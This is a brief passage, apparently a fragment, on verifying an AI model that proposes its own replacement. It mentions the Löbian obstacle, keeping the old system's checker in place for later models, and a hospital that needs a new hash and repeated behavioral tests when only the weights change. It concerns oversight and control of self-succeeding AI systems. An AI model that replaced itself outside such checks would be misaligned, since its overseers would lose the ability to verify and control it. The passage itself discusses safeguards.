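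The new model may later propose its own replacement. The old system can avoid the Löbian obstacle by leaving its checker in place for every later model. If only the weights change, the proofs about the runtime code and the permissions remain valid, but the hospital needs a new hash and would have to repeat all the behavioral tests.
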